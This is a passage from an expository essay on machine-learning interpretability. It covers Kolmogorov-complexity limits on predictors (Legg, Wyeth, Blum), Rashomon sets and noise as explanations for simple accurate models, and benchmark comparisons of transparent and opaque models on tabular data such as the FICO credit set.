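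Description length also depends on the programming language. Since a translator between two languages has a fixed length, switching languages changes K by at most a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that this constant can still matter. For two languages fixed in advance, the difference per bit vanishes as sequences get longer, but for a single sequence, the choice of language can make an arbitrarily large difference. For example, someone could design a language in which one short command prints the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The description length of a particular trained network therefore means little until someone fixes the language.

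### A lower limit on the length of predictors

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a theorem that connects broad learning ability with description length. It concerns programs that read the beginning of an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it may use unlimited time, memory and data. If a predictor p learns every sequence with a description length of at most n, then

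K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that depends on neither n nor p.

The proof uses p to build a sequence that p always predicts wrongly. The first bit is the opposite of p's guess on the empty sequence, and each later bit is the opposite of p's guess given the bits before it. A program can generate this sequence using only p and a few lines that flip its guesses, so the sequence's description length is at most K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence with description length at most n, this one must have a description length above n, so K(p) + c > n.

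For example, if p predicts that each bit will match the previous one, and its first guess is 0, the construction gives 101010…. A slightly longer program can learn this sequence by predicting that each bit will match the one two places back. If that program guesses 0 for the first two bits, applying the construction to it gives 11001100….

Sterkenburg recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. It shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Every real learner therefore needs a bias, an assumption that helps it on some data and makes it fail on others. Predicting with probabilities does not avoid this limit, because the next bit can always be one that the predictor gives a probability of at most ½.

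Legg's limit is nearly exact, since he also describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts using one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs stop producing output, so the predictor must store how many to wait for. This number, h, counts the programs that produce output forever, and storing it takes up almost all of the predictor's length. Unlike knowledge of tyres, the complexity that the theorem requires is therefore information about which programs run forever, which no general procedure can compute.

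### How much a short predictor can learn

The theorem applies only to predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n. A predictor with a narrower range can be far shorter than the sequences it learns. A few lines of code can learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block consists of a billion random bits, because in Legg's set-up the predictor receives the entire past sequence before each prediction and can copy the block from it. The theorem sets a minimum length for the program but doesn't count the memory that holds the past sequence.

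Legg also proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates reasonably fast, meaning that from some point on, the program writes the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. The sequences it can't learn are practically impossible to compute, so the theorem does not show that a learner needs a long program to cope with the real world.

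But this short predictor is too slow to be practical. After 100 bits, it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time, so a predictor with broad abilities can be short only if it is slow. It seems plausible that a system that must recognise a tyre in a fraction of a second has to store a great deal instead of working it out each time, though the theorem does not establish how much.

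The theorem covers all computable predictors, whether transparent or opaque, so the same minimum length applies to a set of readable rules and a neural network that learn the same sequences.

Another theorem in Legg's paper is more relevant to opacity. For any consistent formal system that can express the claim, there is a value of n beyond which no proof in the system shows that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The program would need only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to specify n. But the predictor would have a description length of at least n − c, where c is a constant. For large n, this is longer than the program that prints it, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable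 choices of language and formal system.

Yet a program can be readable even if nobody can prove that it works. For example, a programmer could follow every line of the predictor that runs all programs in parallel, but for large n nobody can prove that the stored value of h is correct.

### Knowledge that looks like noise

Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical models of ideal prediction, used Legg's theorem in a broader argument about compression in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). He describes the argument as intuitive speculation with some scattered mathematics. He believes that an intelligent system could start as a fairly short program, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. If understanding means compression, then deep knowledge has no visible pattern and would be "executable noise" to the right machine, since any remaining pattern would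 allow further compression.

Maximal compression removes visible patterns, but the result may still be readable. If 60% of the bits in a long file are ones, a good compression program can use that fact to shorten the file by about 3%, so a file that no program can shorten has no such regularities left. The formula for flat prices in the first section has only three numbers and almost nothing left to compress, but anyone can understand it.

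Long compressed files are hard to read partly because compression removes redundancy that readers depend on, such as headings, names and repeated phrases. An encyclopedia in a ZIP file looks like noise until someone unzips it. The readable version contains the same knowledge but takes up more space. This reply is weaker for the extreme case Wyeth has in mind, because unpacking the shortest possible program could take an impossibly long time.

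A short program also can't become incompressible on its own. Suppose that it runs without any random choices or outside input. To describe its complete state after a trillion steps, one only has to give the program and the number of steps, which adds about 50 bits. The state may look chaotic, but its description length is still small. Incompressible content has to come from data or random numbers. For a trained network, roughly,

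K(weights) ≤ K(training program) + K(data) + number of random bits used.

A network that learns a game only by playing against itself gets its data from the rules and the training program. It may have millions of unreadable weights and still have a short description: the rules, the training program and the random seed. A model can therefore be opaque even when its description length is small. When the description length is large, as one would expect for a model of the whole world, the complexity comes from the data. The compression argument then depends on the same premise as the argument about tyres, that the world is complicated.

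Trained networks are not maximally compressed. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with their weights, does not change what a network computes. The parity network's 11 hidden units can be in any of 39,916,800 orders, so about 25 bits of any complete list of its weights record only an arbitrary order. Engineers also routinely round the weights of large networks from 16 bits to 8 or 4, often with little loss of accuracy.

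Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random and recorded which function of bits it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often. The probability of a function f was roughly proportional to 2 to the power of −K̃(f), where K̃(f) estimates the function's description length using Lempel–Ziv compression, a relative of the method behind ZIP files. Networks therefore seem to favour highly patterned functions, although the weights that compute them may still look random. Sterkenburg cautions that this is a bias towards simplicity as measured by certain compression programs, not simplicity in some universal sense. Researchers still have to find out for which kinds of data this bias is appropriate.

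Wyeth applies Legg's theorem to the trained language model, which can learn new patterns from the text in its input without any change to its weights. He does not apply it to the training program, which he considers fairly simple. The trained model is the predictor, so its weights count towards its length. If it could learn every sequence up to n from its input, it would need at least n − c bits. But the billions of weights in a language model do not show that it has this ability for any large n, since a predictor can be much longer than necessary. Wyeth does not consider his argument conclusive, because his more rigorous reasons apply less widely.

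### Blum's speedup theorem

Wyeth also relies on a 1967 theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum, which states that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Wyeth takes this as proof that there may be no best method, only an endless series of better ones. It is also one of his reasons for thinking that intelligent algorithms become complicated as they approach the limit of what is possible.

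A comment under *Glass box learners want to be black box* challenges this with a simplified account of the proof. The problem is to simulate the first N programs on a list, where program i runs for a number of steps equal to a tower of N − i twos. Programs near the top therefore run for vastly more steps. With N = 6, the third program runs for a tower of three twos, which is 2^(2²) = 16 steps, the second runs for 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and the first runs for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. A method that stores the first program's result avoids nearly all of the work, and one that also stores the second result avoids most of what is left.

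Eventually the list reaches a program that never halts, although nobody can prove this from the standard axioms of mathematics. The slower method has to run that program, while the faster one looks up the answer in a table. Any finite table of answers can be part of a program, even if no procedure could reliably find the right entries. The commenter adds that there is a fastest method among those provably correct from the standard axioms.

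If this account is right, the theorem gives little support to the idea that learning leads to unreadable complexity. The faster programs get longer, but only by adding answers that a learning system has no reliable way to find. An answer such as "program 17 never halts" is also readable, even if nobody can explain why it is true. The theorem is about the speed of programs for specially constructed problems. For an ordinary problem such as the parity of n bits, every program must read all n bits, and a simple loop does little more than that.

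### Large but readable

Even if broad knowledge has to be long, people may be able to read it in parts. The English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Reading them all at one article a minute for eight hours a day would take about 40 years. But the encyclopedia is decomposable, because anyone can look up "tyre" and check and correct that article without reading the others.

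Byrnes's inference from length to inscrutability is thus convincing only if transparency means simulatability. An exact description of a system can't be shorter than the system's description length. Rudin's index card holds perhaps 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits per character, so a system with a greater description length doesn't fit on one, whatever class of model it belongs to. A summary that leaves out details can be shorter, but it will be wrong about some of them.

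The comparison with an encyclopedia is limited because an encyclopedia can't recognise a tyre. Its readers have to know how to tell a muddy tyre from a tree stump, and few of them could write down how they do it. A working system also has to combine its knowledge. Each statement in Cyc may be clear on its own, but it is much harder to see what follows from thousands of them together.

People who replied to Byrnes on LessWrong disagreed about whether opacity was inevitable. One suggested that researchers might have found a learning algorithm that stores its concepts, even a billion of them, in a known format and uses them in known ways. Another compared the problem to software security, where engineers make programs provably safe by restricting how they write them. Proving that an arbitrary program is safe after it has been written is much harder.

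The second of these replies uses the Collatz conjecture to show how hard it can be to predict what a simple rule will do. Take a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Starting with 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved that every starting number leads to 1. People may therefore be unable to predict what a system will do even if they can read its parts, so engineers would also have to avoid rules of this kind.

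Both replies describe systems that nobody has built on a large scale. A commenter on the other side argues that rule-based systems fell behind in the 1990s and never recovered. In tasks such as recognising speech, a program has to take in many numbers, weigh many pieces of evidence, and produce probabilities. The commenter argues that any system that does this well will be much like a giant matrix. This is a reasonable explanation of why networks won on such tasks, but a giant matrix would be easier to read if each row and column stood for something with a name. Gradient descent does not provide such names, though researchers have since found some structure inside trained networks.

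Kaarel, in a passage quoted in the comments on Wyeth's essay, doubts that a known format would be enough. Kaarel predicts that a system with a fixed structure that learns only the content, such as a program that deduces sentences from given axioms, will either achieve almost nothing without an astronomical amount of computing power or work in ways its designers only think they understand. Someone can know the laws of a universe without understanding the life that arises in it. This is a reason not to confuse the format of knowledge with its content, though Kaarel's prediction is unproven.

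### Opaque knowledge and readable goals

Some people who replied to Byrnes would accept an opaque model of the world if they could read the system's goals. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose method of prediction is separate from the reward it tries to maximise. People can't expect to understand everything a more intelligent system knows about the world, but its goals could be short. One commenter hoped researchers would find a similar separation inside trained networks, so they could replace the learned goals with readable ones. Another said that early plans at MIRI also allowed the final system to be inscrutable, provided its designers could prove that its goals would stay the same as it improved itself.

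A readable goal is hard to rely on because goals refer to things in the world. An instruction to protect human beings is of little use unless the designers can find the part of the model that represents human beings, and the model's concept may differ slightly from theirs. False beliefs can also change what a system does to pursue its goal. In one commenter's example, a system that wants to make paperclips comes to believe that it lives in a simulation and that the people running it will make real paperclips if it performs some unrelated action. People could still read the system's goal, but could no longer use it to predict what the system will do. They would also have to read the parts of the world model that give the goal its meaning and those that predict the results of the system's actions. These parts could be a small fraction of what the system knows, but people would first have to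 find them.

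## Why noisy data often allow a simple model to be accurate

Even with a perfect reading of a loan applicant's file, a bank can't be certain whether the applicant will repay, because people lose their jobs or fall ill after the bank has decided. Of two applicants with identical files, one may repay and the other default. Statisticians call this remaining randomness noise. Rudin and her colleagues at Duke believe noise explains why short, readable models so often match opaque ones in accuracy. In their view, noise leaves many different models about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

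### Rashomon sets and ratios

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proposed a way to measure it. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the error of a model f on the training data, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest such error. The Rashomon set for a margin θ is

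R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

ratio = |R(F, θ)| / |F|.

For infinite classes, volumes replace the counts. Unlike the VC dimension, which depends only on the class, both quantities also depend on the data.

A large set of accurate models makes it easier to find a simple one. Suppose that, in the formula for flat prices, any weight for age between −530 and −480 gives almost the same error. The analyst can then choose −500, which is easy to remember. If only weights between −512.4 and −511.9 were good enough, no round number would work.

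### From many good models to a simple one

In the easiest version of the argument, the simple models are a random sample of the whole class. If a fraction r of the models in that class are good, the chance that m simple models include at least one good one is 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. With r = 1%, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance. Semenova and her co-authors call this setup artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

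Their main theorem replaces the random sample with two assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. The second is that the error changes smoothly, so two models at distance δ differ in error by at most K × δ for some fixed K. Every ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit in it.

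The argument relies heavily on the assumption about distance. If it holds, the best complex model has a simple neighbour whose training error is at most K × δ higher, even if the Rashomon set is tiny. The size of the set matters when the simple models are too thinly spread for that guarantee to be useful. The assumption can also fail. For example, no decision tree limited to ten questions per path comes close to computing the parity of 11 bits. Semenova and colleagues regard their conditions as natural, but concede that most are hard to verify for the methods and data people use in practice.

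They therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public classification data sets, most of them with 15 to 25 columns. For each one, they estimated the Rashomon ratio of decision trees of depth seven, with a margin of 5%, and trained five standard methods, including CART, random forests and logistic regression (a linear model whose output is turned into a probability). Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods' training accuracies were within about 5 points of one another, and their test accuracies were also similar. The methods also performed similarly on some data sets with small ratios, so similar accuracies do not imply a large ratio. A spread of 5 points is wide compared with the differences people argue about in lending or medicine, so these results do not rule out a trade-off of two or three points.

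A "large" ratio in this experiment was only about 10⁻³⁷ percent, so by the random-sample formula one would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be fairly sure of a good one. The ratio is tiny mostly because of how it counts bad trees. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and random yes-or-no labels match one particular labelling with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ percent. The result suggests that many random choices of questions produced a good tree once the leaves had sensible labels. Semenova and colleagues warn that too many irrelevant models in a class make the ratio look artificially small.

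They also compared trees of depth one through seven on each data set. On most, the training error fell with depth at first but soon levelled off, while the ratio kept falling. On the rest, a very shallow tree already fit the training data about as well as a deep one.

### How noise favours simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large. They describe four steps that lead from noise to simple models, some proved and others only observed.

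The first step is that noise makes the measured error more variable. Suppose that a model has an error rate e, and that someone flips each yes-or-no label with probability ρ, which is less than ½. The model now counts as wrong if it was wrong and the label stayed the same, or if it was right and the label flipped:

e′ = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

With e = 10% and ρ = 20%, the new error rate e′ is 26%. Each case contributes an error of 0 or 1, so the variance rises from e(1 − e) = 0.09 to e′(1 − e′), or about 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that noise increases the variance in this way, and extend the result to noise that affects some groups more than others. They cite reports of 8% to 38.5% label noise in real data sets.

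By the same formula, noise shrinks the gaps between models. Error rates of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%, so a gap of 5 points becomes 3, and more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. If the noise comes from chance in the outcomes themselves, the smaller gap is the one that matters, because nobody could have predicted those outcomes. If it comes from clerks entering the wrong labels, the better model is still 5 points more accurate on the true outcomes, and the measured gap understates its advantage.

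In the second step, higher variance makes training results a worse guide to new cases. Let R now be the models whose error on new cases is within a chosen margin of the best possible, σ² the largest variance among them, and n the number of training cases. With probability at least 1 − α, every model f in R satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/α) + √( (2σ²/n) log(|R|/α) ),

where L(f) is the error on new cases. In the example, the rise in variance has the same effect on the square-root term as throwing away about 53% of the data. The inequality is a theorem for finite classes. But it only limits how large the gap can be, and a higher limit does not prove a larger gap, so Semenova and colleagues offer it as motivation. Like the earlier bound on estimation error, the limit also falls as n grows.

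In the third step, analysts choose the complexity of a model, usually by cross-validation, which means setting aside each part of the data in turn, training on the rest and testing on the part set aside. Semenova and colleagues flipped increasing numbers of labels in four real data sets and trained CART trees on them. As they flipped more labels, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. With boosted trees, it selected fewer trees. This step rests on observation, but it matters most for the trade-off, because an analyst who takes it ends up with a simpler model that is also more accurate on new cases. However, the simpler model need not be transparent, for example if it is an ensemble cut from 300 trees to 100.

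The last step is that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. The proof for decision trees assumes that in every leaf of every good tree, the correctly classified cases outnumber the others by at least θ × n. Changing any leaf's label then makes the tree too inaccurate to count as good, so each arrangement of questions has at most one good labelling. A full tree of depth two has 16 possible labellings, one of depth three has 256, and one of depth four has 65,536, so the share of good labellings shrinks as trees get deeper. The proof also assumes that some of the columns are poor predictors on their own.

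Semenova and colleagues say that both assumptions typically hold in practice. But with a margin of 5%, each such leaf must contain at least 5% of the cases, so a tree can have at most 20 of them. The assumption about leaves therefore cannot hold for full trees of depth five or more. For those trees, the evidence is a computation on 14 data sets, in which the ratio fell as the depth rose from one to seven. A similar ratio, which counts distinct sets of predictions, fell on six data sets as linear models gained inputs. A simpler class can have a larger ratio without containing more good models, because it contains fewer models overall.

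Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the class fixed. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets and used a program called TreeFARMS to list every good sparse tree of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. The good trees also tended to disagree with each other more, except on two data sets that were probably very noisy already. This supports the link between noise and the Rashomon effect more directly than the four steps do. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the link is mostly experimental. They prove it directly for ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, but with noise in the inputs rather than the labels.

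### The FICO credit data

The competition on loan repayment that Rudin described in her talk shows how small the differences in accuracy can be. The data, which the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) released in 2018, have 23 columns on credit history, and about half of the applicants defaulted. Entrants had to explain both the whole model and its individual predictions. According to Rudin, the instructions were to create a black box and explain it afterwards. FICO chose the winner by how useful the explanations were to a data scientist, and honoured teams from IBM, Duke and New York University.

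The Duke team ignored that advice and built an additive model with two layers, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). The model sorts the columns into groups, such as those about past delinquency, computes a small additive score for each group, and combines these scores in another small model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists the model's accuracy next to that of six standard methods, averaged over ten test folds.

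| Model | Accuracy | Spread over the folds |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | ±2.0 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | ±2.3 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% | ±2.3 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | ±2.4 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | ±2.2 |
| Support vector machine, flat boundary | 72.0% | ±2.9 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | ±1.7 |

The best opaque model here reaches 72.7% accuracy. Rudin and colleagues also found a seven-leaf decision tree with about 72% accuracy and an 11-column GAM with 72.3%. Each took less than ten seconds to compute. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later paper by the Duke team, reports 73.6% for a single-layer additive model.

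Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Suppose that an analyst tests a black box on 2,000 applicants whom it has not seen and finds an accuracy of 73%. The standard error is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0099,

or about one percentage point. A simple model that scores 72% on the same number of applicants is only one standard error away, so the analyst has little basis for saying which is better.

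A paired test is more sensitive because it compares the two models on the same applicants and ignores those on whom both are right or both are wrong. A lead of one percentage point on 2,000 applicants means 20 more correct answers. If the black box alone is right on 110 applicants and the simple model alone on 90, the lead could easily be luck, since 200 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. If the counts are 40 and 20, chance produces a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. The same one-point lead is therefore much better evidence that the black box is more accurate when the models rarely disagree.

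Opaque models show no advantage in the table. But its results all come from one group of researchers, who had a stake in the transparent entry. Other researchers have since reported 74.75% accuracy for a neural network on the FICO records and at most 72% for their own rules. Accuracies from separate comparisons are hard to compare because each group cleans and splits the data in its own way. Still, the absence of a gap is less certain than the table alone suggests.

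The Rashomon set for these data contains models that reach similar accuracy in quite different ways. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling the ExternalRiskEstimate column raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of the two-layer model by only 1%. Scrambling a measure of how much credit an applicant was using raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not affect the two-layer model.

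Chen and colleagues attribute the near-tie to the fact that each column already has a meaning, so the algorithm does not need to construct its own representation. Judging by its name, ExternalRiskEstimate is itself someone else's prediction of risk, so part of the learning took place before any of these models were trained.

### Rudin's claim and its conditions

In her essay against explaining black boxes, Rudin called it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She wrote that complex models are often no more accurate than simpler ones, particularly when the data are structured and the features are naturally meaningful, a condition people often leave out when they repeat her claim. She accepted that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision, though she thought designers could build some forms of interpretability into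 such networks without losing accuracy. She was therefore denying that the trade-off is universal, and a few good examples are enough to support that claim.

One of Rudin's examples compares two predictors of whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS, a commercial tool in US courts, uses more than 130 factors. Three learned rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This shows that a simple model can match an established product, but it is weak evidence about opaque learned models because, as she points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it might be perfectly readable if its owner published it.

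Rudin's work for the New York power grid is more relevant. From 2007, her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and Rudin recalls that boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Engineers who could read the model then helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. The project shows why transparency helps during development, but it doesn't show that the final model must be transparent, since anyone can train an opaque model on the corrected data.

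In her later statements, Rudin treats noise as the main condition for simple models to be accurate. In 2024, she and her colleagues wrote that there is no trade-off "in many domains", and focused on tabular data with uncertain outcomes. They also claimed, more boldly, that knowing noise is present is enough to tell, before seeing any data, whether simple and accurate models will exist.

Noisy data do not always allow a simple model to be accurate. Suppose 100,000 random 11-bit inputs are labeled by parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. Each of the 2,048 possible inputs appears about 49 times, so a lookup table that stores the more frequent label for each input will almost always store the right one, and will predict new noisy labels with about 80% accuracy. A decision tree that can check only ten bits per path still gets only 50%,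 with or without the noise, because parity depends on all 11 bits.

Rudin's 2025 article on Breiman avoids this objection by adding a second condition. The data must be noisy enough to produce a Rashomon effect, and the simple class must also be able to represent the functions of the complex class well enough. Small trees cannot represent parity well enough to meet the second condition. The argument is sound when both conditions hold, but an analyst can rarely check the second without trying to build the simple model.

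### Clean labels and raw inputs

If the labels come from a complicated function without noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. Rudin and colleagues use this to explain why replacing a finished black box with a simple imitation usually reduces accuracy. The outputs of a fixed model contain no noise, so the imitation has to reproduce every quirk of the model to match it. A short tree may imitate a network badly and still predict the real outcomes as well as the network does, so a failed distillation is not good evidence that the task needs an opaque model.

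Simple models can also do well on data with little noise. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has very little noise, but its digits are so easy to separate that almost any method does well. Rudin and colleagues count wide margins between classes, like those in MNIST, as a cause of large Rashomon sets separate from noise.

In her 2025 article, Rudin divides machine learning problems into noisy ones, in which the same input can have different outcomes, and ones without noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. She places vision and language in the second group and grants that very complex neural networks dominate both. On noisy problems, she writes, such networks have not made noticeable progress "because they can't".

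Language does not fit this division well. After the words "she opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or many others, so predicting it is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition. Yet large networks do it far better than any model that fits on a sheet of paper, because the underlying pattern is complicated and there is enough text to learn it from. Noise removes the advantage of complex models only if there is no complicated pattern or too little data to learn one.

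The amount of noise also depends on which inputs the model receives. Whether someone repays a loan may be almost random given only their age and income, but more predictable given every payment they made in the past five years. A simple model that matches a complex one on 23 summary columns may still be less accurate than it when both are given the full list of payments. That list is closer to raw input, because a single payment means little until it is combined with others. An analyst can build useful combinations by hand, as credit bureaus have done for decades, and give them to a GAM, or a network can learn its own. The noise in the outcome does not determine which approach will find better features.

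## Comparisons on tabular data

In 1993, Robert Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* tested rules that use a single column of a table. His program, 1R, picked the column that best predicted the answer on the training data. On most of the 16 data sets he tried, which researchers were then using to compare learning methods, 1R was only a few percentage points less accurate than C4, a leading program for growing decision trees. This result cast doubt on both the more complex methods and the data sets used to test them, because a data set where one column is nearly enough can't show what a complex model is good for.

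According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), many people still believed almost three decades later that complex models always predict better than interpretable ones. It recommends starting with linear models and trees, then moving on to GAMs, and measuring what each step adds. Researchers have now made such comparisons on hundreds of data sets. Whether the opaque model predicts better depends heavily on the data and on which two models are compared.

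### Short models against black boxes

Some researchers count a model as transparent only if it is short. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison of black boxes with "white boxes", meaning a few rules, a small tree or a linear model with few weights. It covered nearly 100 classification data sets, where the task is to predict a category, such as whether a firm will go bankrupt. On almost 70% of them, a white box could replace the black box without loss of accuracy. On the other 30 or so, the white box did worse. The article cites a limit of about seven rules for what people can take in. A longer transparent model might have matched the black box on some of the remaining data sets.

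The size of the gap varies enormously between data sets. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested five standard models and one of their own on seven tables. They scored the models by macro F1. For each class,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and R is the share of the class's members that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

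| Data set | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (CR) | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.716 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| Income (AD) | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| Spam (SB) | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| Customer churn (CH) | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
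| Car ratings (CA) | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Forest cover (CO) | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| Gestures (GE) | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.634 |

On the credit data, logistic regression scores 0.701 against 0.716 for boosted trees, and it beats both the random forest and the neural network. Elhadri and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.032 in their experiments, so the 0.015 difference may well be due to chance.

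The gesture data contains the speeds and accelerations of a speaker's hands and wrists, which are closer to raw input than a borrower's credit history is. The task is to identify which of five phases a gesture is in. Logistic regression scores 0.224, the decision tree 0.448 and boosted trees 0.638. Random guessing would score about 0.2 at best, so logistic regression has learned almost nothing. The decision tree scores 0.19 below boosted trees, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

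On the churn data, the gap between boosted trees and a transparent model depends heavily on which transparent model is used. The gap is 0.149 with logistic regression and 0.015 with the decision tree.

The car data has 1,728 rows, one for each possible combination of six properties, such as price and safety. The ratings come from a hierarchy of rules that people wrote down, and those rules are a transparent model with a perfect score. The necessity claim is therefore false for this task, even though boosted trees beat the ordinary decision tree by 0.042, which looks like evidence for the gap claim. The very low score of logistic regression may partly reflect how the categories were turned into numbers. If a program codes "high", "low" and "medium" alphabetically as 1, 2 and 3, the numbers don't follow the order of the categories, so a linear model can't learn a sensible slope.

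XNNTab, the model Elhadri and colleagues propose, starts with an ordinary neural network. A second network splits its hidden values into a longer list of features, only some of which are active for any one row. A separate program searches for a short rule that describes each feature, such as "aged 20 or under and works less than 25 hours a week". The prediction is a weighted sum of the features. XNNTab stays within 0.01 of the plain neural network on every data set, and comes within 0.004 of boosted trees on the gesture data set.

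Elhadri and colleagues call XNNTab fully interpretable, which seems generous to me. A prediction about forest cover combines 115 active features on average. In their examples from the income data, the rules cover between 24% and 82% of the cases that strongly activate a feature, and for some features the program finds no rule. The gap on the gesture data is almost zero if XNNTab counts as transparent and 0.19 if it doesn't.

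The table also omits GAMs, although they are the obvious comparison. A team presenting a new transparent model has little reason to seek out the strongest existing one, so the table may overstate the gap between existing transparent models and boosted trees.

### GAMs against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned the models in 68,500 runs, about 245 for each pair of model and data set. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data, and that it is a misconception that only black boxes can be accurate. Accurate GAMs rule out a strict trade-off, in which transparency always reduces accuracy, but black boxes could still be more accurate on some of the 20 data sets or slightly more accurate on average.

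Nearly all of these comparisons include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern GAM. The EBM divides each column into bins, such as ages 30 to 32, and learns how much each bin adds to or subtracts from the prediction. It builds up these amounts through many small corrections. This produces a lookup table for each column, which anyone can plot as a curve with steps. An analyst can also let the EBM add tables for pairs of columns.

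*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six models on 40 data sets and ranks them on each one, with 1 as the best rank. By average rank, the EBM, a transparent model, performs about as well as boosted trees. Its average is 2.75, compared with 2.80 for LightGBM and 3.20 for XGBoost, two popular programs for boosted trees.

But the EBMs contain 3,273 components on average, too many for anyone to hold in mind, so they are decomposable but not simulatable. The same comparison includes two new compact models with roughly 100 components. Their AUC is on average 0.6 to 1.4 points lower than that of the EBM and the boosted trees. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, than to a randomly chosen negative one. The compact models therefore put about one more pair in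 every 100 in the wrong order. On these data, a gap of about one point appears only if a transparent model has to be short as well as decomposable.

GAMs lose accuracy when the answer depends on many columns jointly, and the parity function is an extreme case. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) helps show how often this matters in practice. It covers 143 published papers in which researchers had tried both GAMs and neural networks on real tables, with 430 data sets in total. Those researchers judged the network better on 27% of the data sets, the GAM better on 19%, and the two equal on 9%. On most of the rest their verdict was unclear, often because they were promoting a third model.

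Doohan and colleagues therefore analysed the reported scores directly. For regression, in which the model predicts a number, they used

log(error of the GAM / error of the network),

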